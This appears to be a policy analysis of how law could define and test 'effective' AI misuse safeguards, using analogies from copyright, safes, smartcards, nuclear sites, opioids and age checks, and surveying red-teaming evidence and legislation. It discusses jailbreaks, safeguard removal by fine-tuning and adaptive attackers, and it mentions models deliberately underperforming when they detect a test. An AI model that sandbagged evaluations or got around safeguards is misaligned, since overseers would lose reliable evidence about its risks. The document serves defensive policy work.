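Article 6(3) of the EU's Copyright Directive instead counts a measure as effective if rightholders control the use of a work through a process, such as encryption, "which achieves the protection objective". Those words seem to require that the measure work, and one Finnish court read them that way. Välimäki, the defendants' lawyer, describes the case in *Legal limits of technological protection measures in Europe* (2009). Activists had posted code for defeating CSS on a web forum and then turned themselves in to the police. In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court acquitted them. It decided that CSS was no longer effective because free programs that defeated it had been easy to find since 1999, and some operating systems came with one installed.

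The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal in May 2008, though it imposed no fines. It reasoned that the studios meant CSS to prevent copying in normal use, and that a normal user wouldn't bypass it by accident. It also objected that, under the lower court's approach, a measure would almost automatically lose its legal protection once somebody had illegally broken it. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal that December. Välimäki complains that "effective" means nothing if the owner only has to intend to protect something.

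That complaint seems right about what the word means. But a low standard makes sense for a law that punishes the person who breaks a measure. Breaking into a house is still burglary even if the lock is weak. If a measure lost its legal protection once someone broke it, the first person to break it would make it legal for everyone else to do the same.

Most AI safeguard laws instead use a finding that a safeguard is effective to excuse the company that made it or to let the company release a product. The American test would be far too lenient for that, because a filter that blocks plainly worded requests works "in the ordinary course of its operation", even if a published jailbreak defeats it in 10 minutes. A legislature could reasonably use this test for an offence of deliberately jailbreaking a model to get help with a weapon, because a weak filter shouldn't be a defence to that charge.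 It would then need a separate, stricter definition for developers.

EU law no longer distinguishes between the two purposes. *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* (2026), a case in the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a free online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts. Copyright in parts of the manuscripts lasts until 2037 in the Netherlands but has expired in Belgium and some other countries. The publishers used geo-blocking to block visitors from countries where the copyright still applies. Dutch readers could get round this with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else, and the copyright owner sued.

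The judges used the definition in Article 6(3) to decide whether the publishers had infringed copyright, so here an "effective" measure excuses whoever installed it. They also set a stricter standard, requiring geo-blocking to be state of the art, though a VPN may still defeat it, according to the court's press release, *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026). De Brauw's *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), by the publishers' lawyers, lists other considerations, including the measure's suitability for its purpose, its cost and practicality, whether a less restrictive measure would protect as well, and how people might get around it.

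The stakes in this case were too low for the ruling to show that a state-of-the-art AI filter is effective however easily people bypass it, as an AI developer might argue. If the judges were too lenient, some Dutch readers will see the manuscripts before 2037. If they had been too strict, publishers might have withheld the work even where it was free to read. That danger was central to the court's reasoning, according to Wolters Kluwer's *State-of-the-Art Geo-Blocking is Good Enough, Even if VPNs Enable Circumvention*. With a model that helps with biological weapons, being too lenient could do far more harm than being too strict.

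Two smaller parts of the ruling apply better to AI. The website also asked visitors to tick a box confirming that they were in a permitted country, and the judges refused to count this as an effective measure because it depended on the user's honesty. A box that asks users to confirm that they are vaccine researchers should be treated the same way. The ruling also holds the publisher, not the VPN company, responsible for the infringement if the geo-blocking is inadequate. By analogy, a developer with poor safeguards shouldn't escape responsibility by blaming whoever supplied the jailbreak.

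### Safes and smartcards

The safe industry states how long a product resists attack instead of calling it "effective". Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-15 if its door withstands 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, drills and similar equipment. For TL-30, testers get 30 minutes and can also use power saws and cutting wheels. For TXTL-60, they get an hour and can add torches and explosives. Only time spent working on the safe counts, and the testers can study the design beforehand.

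American drug-control rules specify how long some safes must resist a break-in. A manufacturer or distributor that stores strong opioids in a safe generally needs one that can withstand one person working for 10 minutes to force it open, 30 minutes to get in by stealth, or 20 hours to manipulate the lock. Depending on its contents, the safe may also need an alarm that alerts the police or a security company.

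Ten minutes of resistance can be enough for a safe, because it only has to hold until somebody arrives. The time an expert needs to breach an AI safeguard should likewise be judged against how quickly the developer would respond. Forty hours is substantial protection if the developer notices the attempt on the first day and closes the account, but much less if nobody is watching.

A basic safe rating also covers only the door and front. For a stronger class, testers may attack all six sides. Similarly, a figure from tests of biological misuse covers only one part of a model's safeguards.

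Secure chips and software have a more elaborate system, the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying IT security. The EU has built a cybersecurity certification scheme on it. Evaluators give each possible attack points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association that sets standards for secure chips, gives the ranges for several of these factors in the general method. An attack that takes more than six months gets the maximum of 19 points for time. Points for expertise range from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of several kinds of expert, and points for knowledge range from 0 for public information to 11 for closely held secrets.

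The table below gives rough scores for Case A, the hosted model that takes skilled testers 40 hours to breach. The right-hand column shows the same jailbreak after someone posts it online.

| Factor | Finding the jailbreak | Points | Copying it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One working week | 1 | Minutes | 0 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | None | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | None | 0 | None | 0 |
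| Access | An account, easy to get | 1 | An account, easy to get | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary computer | 0 | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **8** | | **1** |

Under the general method, a product counts as resistant to a "basic" attacker only if every workable attack scores at least 10. For a "high" attacker, the minimum is 25. Case A fails the lowest grade, although 40 hours is a good result by the standards of today's AI models. If the same expert needed between two weeks and a month, time would earn 4 points and the total would rise to 11. A legislature shouldn't adopt this scale without adjusting it, since it wasn't designed for chatbots. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a week of expert work is a lot.

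In the version for smartcards, such as bank cards, evaluators score the difficulty of finding an attack and the difficulty of repeating it separately, then add the two scores (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). GlobalPlatform's comparison lists up to 6 points for the time needed to find an attack and up to 10 for the time needed to repeat it. An attack that takes months to find but seconds to repeat therefore misses most of the points available for time. That seems right for jailbreaks too.

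GlobalPlatform also distinguishes cards from connected devices. It calls an attack that scales across connected devices "catastrophic", but makers regularly patch these devices, whereas many cards are hard or impossible to update. A hosted model is closer to a connected device. A published model is exposed to attacks that scale, like a connected device, but is as hard to patch as a card.

### Nuclear sites

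The buyer of a safe decides whether a 30-minute rating is enough. For nuclear power plants, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides how much protection is enough by specifying the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, which it calls the design basis threat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, may have help from an insider, and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The number of attackers and other details are confidential.

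The Commission then tests the defences with mock attacks, which federal law has required at least once every three years at each plant since 2005. In an earlier programme in the 1990s, mock attackers found significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants they tested, even though the Commission had approved those plants' security plans and the operators had months of warning. A regulator that had only read the plans would have missed these weaknesses, and an AI regulator that only read developers' safety frameworks could miss similar ones.

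The rule also limits the operator's responsibility. A plant doesn't have to defeat an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. An AI law needs a similar limit, because without one a developer could never know whether it had done enough. For example, the law could require safeguards to hold against a small group with specialist skills and a large budget, but not against a foreign intelligence agency using all its resources. If the government judged that hostile states were likely to attack a model's safeguards and that the harm would be severe, it would have to restrict the model or help defend it.

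But whoever defines the attacker can weaken the standard without seeming to. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Commission had revised its definition of the threat after the attacks of September 2001. Commission staff had dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The auditors thought this made it look as though the Commission had considered what the industry could reasonably defend against, rather than only what terrorists might do. If an AI regulator did the same, its floor would become a comparison with current practice. It should therefore define the attacker using evidence about who might misuse the capability, and only then ask whether any developer can meet the standard.

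### Abuse-deterrent opioids

People who misuse slow-release opioid painkillers often crush the tablets and snort or inject the powder to get the whole dose at once. Some manufacturers make tablets that are hard to crush or that turn into a gel in water. Under 2015 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer that wants to describe a tablet as abuse-deterrent should supply results from laboratory attempts to defeat it, measurements of how the manipulated drug enters the blood, and trials in which experienced drug users rate how much they like it. The FDA accepts that an abuse-deterrent tablet can still be abused. After the tablet goes on sale, the manufacturer has to study whether abuse falls.

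Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a tablet of this kind in August 2010. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that, among people entering treatment for opioid dependence, the share naming OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6% to 12.8% in under two years. A smaller group answered further questions. Of those who had misused both versions, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new tablet, and two-thirds had moved to another opioid, most often heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula later found that heroin deaths rose faster after 2010 in states where more people had misused OxyContin, and they attributed a substantial share of the national increase to the new tablet. The tablet seems to have worked as its designers intended, but many of the people it deterred ended up in greater danger.

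With Opana ER, another slow-release opioid, the danger came from the crush-resistant version itself. Its manufacturer, Endo, introduced that version in 2012, but the FDA didn't let the company describe it as abuse-deterrent. Data collected after the launch showed people moving from snorting the drug to injecting it. Investigators linked the injections to an HIV outbreak in Indiana and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the tablet, the first time it had asked a company to withdraw an opioid because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed that July.

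An AI safeguard could have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 people a month use a hosted service to make sexual images of people they know, and each makes 10. A new filter stops 900 of them. If 300 of those move to an unfiltered open model and make 40 images each, the monthly total rises from 10,000 to 13,000, even though the filter performs very well in tests. These numbers are invented, and most people may give up instead. Only evidence from after the release can show whether the total rises or falls.

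Declaring the filter inadequate because another company's model is worse would be unfair and would reward developers for leaving filters out. The FDA kept the new OxyContin on the market. The Opana case suggests a narrower rule that holds a developer responsible when its safeguard pushes people towards a more dangerous way of using its own products. For example, a filter might block requests in the chat service, where the developer monitors conversations, but leave the same capability open through an unmonitored fine-tuning service.

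### Online age checks

Britain's Online Safety Act contains the most direct attempt to regulate how well a digital barrier works. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom, the communications regulator, judges these checks by four criteria. A check must be technically accurate, meaning it gets ages right under test conditions, and robust, meaning it also works in real conditions, including when children try to fool it. It must also be reliable, giving consistent results from sound evidence, and fair, avoiding bias against particular groups.

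Ofcom names methods that can satisfy the criteria, such as matching a face to a photo ID or checking with a bank. It doesn't accept a user's own statement of age, for much the same reason that the EU judges rejected the click box on the Anne Frank website. The law firm Wolf Theiss suggests this part of the judgment may also affect age checks.

People started getting round the checks immediately. VPN apps topped the British download charts within days, and video game players found they could fool one face-scanning check with a picture of a character. Ofcom reported that the number of daily VPN app users rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in August 2025, then fell to around 900,000 by November. The figures don't show how many of these users were children, and many adults would rather use a VPN than show identification to a pornography site.

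Ofcom hasn't treated VPN use as proof that age checks are ineffective, though it has fined companies whose checks fell short, including £1 million for the pornography company AVS Group in December 2025. For a check to count as robust, Ofcom expects services to deal with workarounds that children can easily find and are reasonably likely to use. In effect, it judges checks by whether they stop an ordinary child. This is sensible when one aim is to keep young children from coming across pornography by accident, because a check can do that even if a determined sixteen-year-old gets past it.

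A law on sexual deepfakes could also assume that the attacker is an ordinary user, since many of the people who make them are teenagers with no special skills. A law on biological weapons would need to assume a far more capable attacker. Ordinary users' abilities also change over time. If most fifteen-year-olds already have a VPN on their phones, an age check that ignores VPNs isn't robust by Ofcom's criterion, even if it was when the service installed it.

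### Resistance to a named attacker for a stated effort

Välimäki's clients argued that a measure is either effective or not, and can't be effective against some users and ineffective against others. For AI safeguards, a law should say the opposite. Instead of asking whether a safeguard is effective, it could ask whether it withstands a named attacker for a stated amount of work. A clause for hosted models might read like this:

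*The safeguards must withstand three specialists in jailbreaking, with ordinary accounts, no inside knowledge and $50,000 of computing, for the number of working hours that the regulator specifies for the capability concerned.*

The details are invented. For sexual images, the attacker might instead be a member of the public who searches online for an hour. A legislature can choose the attacker by considering who is likely to cause the harm, which is easier than estimating the probability of an attack. Developers would know what their safeguards had to withstand. The requirement would also work as a risk floor, since it wouldn't depend on what competitors do. The UK AI Security Institute already measures expert effort in roughly this way, so a regulator wouldn't have to invent the measurement.

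This approach is weak because the law would measure the first attacker's work, while the harm may come from later attackers. A burglar who spends 30 minutes opening a safe doesn't save the next burglar any time on the next safe. But once someone has spent 40 hours finding a jailbreak, everyone else can use it without repeating that work. If 1,000 people use it, those 40 hours average 2.4 minutes per person.

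The judge in the American DVD case saw this problem in 2000 and compared it to an epidemic. Closing a poisoned well ends the outbreak it caused, but finding the first patient does little to stop a disease that spreads from person to person. Programs like DeCSS spread in the second way, because everyone who receives a copy can pass on a perfect one.

A group planning an attack, however, has good reason to keep its jailbreak secret, since publishing it would alert the developer. A second group would then have to repeat the 40 hours of work. For weapons, the first attacker's effort may therefore be a fairly good measure of a safeguard's strength, although the developer may also take longer to fix a secret jailbreak. That effort is a poor measure for sexual images, because users have every reason to share tips.

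The law can reduce the problem by considering how hard an attack is to repeat, as smartcard evaluators do. For a hosted model, that difficulty depends mostly on how soon the developer notices the jailbreak and whether the fix also stops close variations. The clause above would need a second sentence limiting how long a known jailbreak may keep working.

For a published model, a deadline for repairs achieves nothing, and one capable person can remove the safeguards for everybody. The stated effort would therefore have to exceed the effort that the most capable likely attacker would make over all the years that people might want the model.

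## What evidence would show that a safeguard is effective?

A law that requires safeguards to withstand a stated amount of effort by a specified type of attacker also needs a way to check whether they do. The simplest way is a fixed test with a pass mark. China has such a test for chatbots and the United States has one for medicine bottles, but this method works much better for medicine bottles than for chatbots.

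### Pass marks for chatbots and bottles

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, covers generative AI services for the public. It lists 31 kinds of risky content, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and the unauthorised use of someone's likeness. Whoever prepares the assessment writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and updates them monthly. An assessor then tries at least 300 of each. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. In a separate test of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's output must contain none of the 31 kinds of risky content.

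The limit on false refusals is a strength, and the EU ban on sexual deepfake systems has no comparable limit. But a model that answers 15 of the 300 forbidden questions still passes. If 5% of harmful requests get through, someone who makes 20 independent requests has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The standard also calls for providers to guard against malicious inputs, but assessors check this by reading the provider's documents and logs. According to a note in the English translation, the standard mainly addresses accidents, not deliberate abuse.

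The United States tests child-resistant packaging on the children it is meant to stop. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging*, testers give a closed package to each of 50 children aged between 42 and 51 months and ask them to open it. After five minutes, an adult silently shows them how, tells them they can use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still have failed by the end. If the result is too close to call, the testers add more groups of 50, up to a total of 200 children. Adults are tested too, and at least 90% of them must open the package within five minutes, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*.

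The regulation defines child-resistant packaging as "significantly difficult" for children under five to open, and adds that this doesn't mean that no child can. A fixed percentage works here because young children don't study the bottles or publish ways to open them, and this year's children are about as good at opening them as last year's. Manufacturers can also design bottles to pass the test without making the result misleading, because if 200 four-year-olds can't open a cap, most others won't be able to either. By contrast, a developer that trains its model to refuse 500 known questions may not have made it any better at refusing other questions.

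### What a clean result proves

If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail, the true breach rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3% per attempt, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.3%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

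If testers make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per attempt, the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes therefore never gives much reassurance about an attacker who can try as often as the testers did.

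| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible breach rate (95% confidence) | Chance that 1,000 tries succeed at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) concludes that ordinary test sets are big enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. A set of 299 prompts can rule out a 1% failure rate. For much rarer failures, no affordable number of prompts would be enough, so Kaur thinks regulators should stop asking for bigger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

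Testers can run fewer queries and extrapolate from the results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among up to 10,000 later ones. In its jailbreak experiments, though, the test queries and the later ones came from the same pool, so the forecast does not cover an attacker who looks for queries the testers never thought of.

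### Why the bound fails against someone who adapts

The 0.3% bound is justified only if each attempt has the same chance of success and real attackers choose their attempts as the testers did. An adaptive attacker violates both conditions by using each refusal to choose the next attempt, so the thousandth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first.

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests show how much the choice of attacks matters, even when attackers don't adapt. Expert-assembled jailbreaks were universal about 12 times as often against Grok 4.5 as random combinations from the same pool of techniques, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues add that the experts hadn't tailored their jailbreaks to any particular model, so they could probably have done better. A legal limit on attack success rate would therefore mean very little unless it specified who attacks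 and how. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons are between attack success rates that aren't comparable.

A clean result can also be stronger evidence that a safeguard works when the attackers are skilled. In Kaur's invented example, a team would breach a weak safeguard 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the safeguard is strong rise ninefold. If each prompt in a fixed set would breach a weak safeguard 0.1% of the time and a strong one 0.05% of the time, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the team would breach a strong safeguard 85% of the time, its failure raises the odds by only half.

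Before a regulator treats a team's failure to break a safeguard as evidence that the safeguard works, it should check how skilled the team is, for instance by having it attack a system with known weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a less experienced team that finds none may simply have missed them. If a team nearly always succeeds eventually, the useful evidence is how long it took to break the safeguard.

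### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process rather than a single test. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering and what it assumes. It then lists the safeguards, including access controls and measures that keep the other safeguards working over time. Next it gathers evidence, partly from outsiders, and plans regular reassessments. Finally it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient together, and ideally lets third parties criticise its reasoning.

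A developer should write the requirement before seeing its results, because otherwise it can choose one that those results happen to meet. The principles leave the level of protection to the developer, so a law that adopted them would still have to set that level.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer wants to show that its hosted model doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a set limit. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on the project.

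Experts write harmful requests that cover the help someone would need to misuse the model. Testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's). This gives a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer tells testers when they would have been banned instead of banning them, and adds to their hours the time a separate team needed to get around a ban.

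The developer then estimates how many people the delay would put off. Expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of people who try each year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The chance of success after working for a time *t* is *p(t)*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Safeguards shift *p(t)* later. If a novice needs 30 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60, the same chance of success arrives only on day 90.

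Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people make an attempt each year and anyone who persists long enough has a 1% chance of success. If an attempt takes 30 days with the unprotected model and half of them would persist that long, the model leads to 0.1 successes a year on average. If safeguards raise the time to 90 days and only a tenth would persist, this falls to 0.02. Without any model there might be 0.005 successes a year, so the protected model adds 0.015. If each success killed 1,000 people, that would be 15 extra deaths a year on average, which the developer compares with its limit.

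Testing continues after release, and testers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as a real attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to use the answers, so a month was enough time to respond.

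### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The hardest one to make cautious is the estimate of how long people would persist, because hardly anyone has studied would-be bioterrorists trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards. In the example above, if a quarter of them rather than a tenth would last 90 days, the extra successes triple to 0.045 a year. Measuring the testers' hours precisely doesn't make the estimate of persistence more reliable.

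The risk model also assumes that attempts are independent and that their yearly number is fixed. But a published jailbreak would help every attacker at once, and it might attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. The risk model also covers only novices, so the developer has to argue separately that the AI model wouldn't much help a well-funded group with a trained biologist. The evidence for that is mostly expert opinion.

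The one-month deadline starts only when the developer notices the problem. If attackers keep a jailbreak secret and the testers don't find it, the three months can run out before the developer has done anything. Clymer and colleagues also leave open what to do about harms that take hours instead of months. Their argument therefore can't simply be applied to sexual images of real people, where a single successful request does the damage.

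Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues considered this a safe assumption, partly because models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass testing. In July 2026, Kaur pointed out that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test. If a model took more care to refuse because it recognised the testers, more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

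Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is better than none. That seems right for a developer deciding what to fix, but a regulator should be wary of the final number. The regulator should ask for the argument behind it and make the developer show how the result changes under less favourable assumptions. The result is useful if the risk stays below the limit even when most people persist for months, but not if raising an assumed fraction from a tenth to a quarter changes the conclusion.

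### How evidence misleads

Developers can train for a test they know. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to train, but if the official assessment uses the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned them. Clymer and colleagues would hide the test requests from the people who build the safeguards. A regulator could also compare results on old and new questions. If a model refuses 98% of the old questions and 80% of equally harmful new ones, the 80% figure should count.

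Short tests make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If the chance of a breach is the same in every hour of work, then by the same reasoning as before, 100 hours without a breach show with 95% confidence only that the average time to breach is at least about 33 hours. To show an average of at least 100 hours, testers would have to work for 300 hours without a breach. Even these estimates are too favorable to the safeguard, because testers are less likely to breach it in the early hours, while they are still learning how the system works.

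Testers' pay also matters, because a tester who could sell a jailbreak for ten times the official reward has an obvious reason not to report it. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving contractors a wage plus a bonus for finding breaches, replacing those who do much worse than the rest, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer.

Counts of hours and attempts can also be less reliable than they look. In Anthropic's tests of its newer filters, participants reported their own working time, so the 27-hour average for breaching the first design depends on their honesty and memory. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from people who had more than 5% of their requests blocked, because others may have joined to use the model for something else. Without that rule, harmless requests would have counted as attempts and made the safeguards look more thoroughly tested than they were.

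A sound test can still cover the wrong product. Suppose a developer tests its consumer app with every filter on, but sells the same model to businesses with some filters off. Attackers will look for a way into the business version, and the app's results don't show how hard that version is to misuse. The developer should have to list every product and access programme that uses the model, with the safeguards active in each, and test the one with the weakest safeguards.

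A log of what the filters caught leaves out the worst cases, because a successful jailbreak gets past the filters. One way to estimate how many breaches go undetected is to have outside testers secretly carry out some of their own. If the testers succeed 50 times and the developer's monitoring detects 30 of those breaches, it catches about 60%. If it also detected 12 real breaches that year, the true number was probably nearer 20. Real attackers may hide better than the testers, so this estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that there were still important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because models change too quickly for researchers to study them under realistic conditions.

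### What bounties and outside access add

A bounty programme pays anyone who reports a working jailbreak. It attracts a wider range of people than a company could hire, and it continues after release. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats such a programme as a possible source of continuous information about risk. But a month without reports could mean that the safeguards worked, or that the reward was too low and nobody tried. A developer that cites a lack of reports as evidence should publish the reward, the number of participants and an estimate of the hours they spent.

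Independent researchers can test what a developer would prefer to leave alone, but they usually need its permission. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. A company can close the account of someone who breaks its safeguards to report a weakness, and the work may look just like misuse to the company. A law that relies on outside evidence should protect researchers who follow agreed rules.

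Outside testers also need more access than an ordinary account gives. To tell whether a jailbroken answer is dangerous, they have to compare it with the model's answer when its safeguards are off. They also need to know which safeguards are active, or they may attack a version that no customer uses.

### What would be enough in the three cases

In case A, where skilled testers need 40 hours to breach the hosted model, the evidence on biology should come from several teams that have shown their skill on other systems. They should start with every jailbreak already in circulation, just as children testing a child-resistant bottle are shown how it opens. Clymer and colleagues also suggest a way to test repairs. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer creates several variations and gives them to different testers to see which still work after the fix. Planting breaches would show how often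 the monitoring detects an attack.

Since 40 hours won't stop a determined group, a licence should depend mainly on the results for monitoring and repair. If the planted breaches go unnoticed, the evidence isn't good enough, however skilled the testers were. A court hearing a negligence claim could accept weaker evidence, but even there, a developer that had to prove its measures were appropriate, as data controllers do under the EU ruling in C-340/21, would struggle without test records.

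For sexual images, the bottle test is a better model. A regulator could ask 200 ordinary adults to spend half an hour trying to make a banned image of a consenting volunteer, then show them the methods circulating online and give them another half hour. If nobody succeeded, the plausible success rate among such people would be at most about 1.5%. At that rate, up to about 1,500 people would succeed if 100,000 tried. Because people share new methods, the regulator would also have to repeat the test every few months, which regulators of toys and bottles rarely need to do.

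Case B, the fine-tuning service, needs evidence about customers who damage the safeguards by accident and customers who try to remove them. To find accidental damage, testers could examine a random sample of customers' versions with the provider's filters on. If 59 versions all pass, then with 95% confidence no more than about 5% of the rest would fail. A random sample is unlikely to include the one customer who is trying to remove the safeguards, so skilled testers also have to pose as customers and try to remove them. Some of their training files should be very small, because Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

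The safety case for hosted models doesn't work in case C, because it assumes that the developer can correct problems within a month and that nobody outside the company can remove the safeguards. Neither is true once the weights are public. The developer has to argue instead that the model can't give dangerous help even after a capable attacker has altered it, using the worst-case tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b. The model in case C would fail these tests, because after $200 of fine-tuning it gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon.

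A different open model might pass, but a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. One confirmed success in eliciting the dangerous capability proves that the model has it, whereas Kaur points out that failing to elicit it with a set of test prompts is almost no evidence about whether another method would work. Testers should therefore be free to train the model on the missing material, and it should still fall well short of the danger level afterward. If the model only just passes, the developer should keep the weights private.

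## Who should decide, and when should the decision lapse?

A law has to settle who decides, from the test results, whether safeguards are good enough. In California the developer decides, in the EU a public body can overrule the developer, and three bills in the US Congress would let the federal government block a model. The law also has to settle how long a favourable decision lasts, because attackers keep trying to defeat the safeguards after testing ends.

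### The developer as judge

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, but it decides for itself whether its safeguards are adequate. The state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking the framework, but no official can order it to adopt a stricter one.

California's legislature had earlier passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a copy of a legislative committee's analysis, that bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, required outside audits and created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

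New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December in exchange for amendments that dropped this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will assess developers and publish yearly reports, but it won't approve releases.

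### A public body that can overrule the developer

The EU's AI Act also leaves the first decision to the developer. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, a signatory must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office may therefore have only about a week to read the framework before release, and the Code doesn't require the Office's approval.

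The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require better safeguards or order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong for a hosted model because correcting it late still helps.

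### The bills in Congress

No American federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Practice has since become stricter. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, licensing, and report that a White House body has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

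| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who judges the safeguards | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | The developer, then the AI Office | The European Commission |
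| FRONTIER Act | Revised in November, not law | Independent verifiers | The federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent verifiers and a regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, under revision | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, on the government's evidence |

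The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion, and its safeguards leave a 10% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the safeguards pass. The test sets no maximum level of risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with very weak safeguards.

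Critics mostly objected to other parts of that text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that it would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* was more precise, saying that employees could use the bill's confidential reporting channel but that the bill would not protect their jobs. That matters for safeguards because employees may know about a weakness months before outsiders do. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, defended the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases, calling it the strongest proposal to date because of its auditing rules and narrower override of state law.

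Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version in November. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. But none of the three would override stronger state laws, so the critics won on that point.

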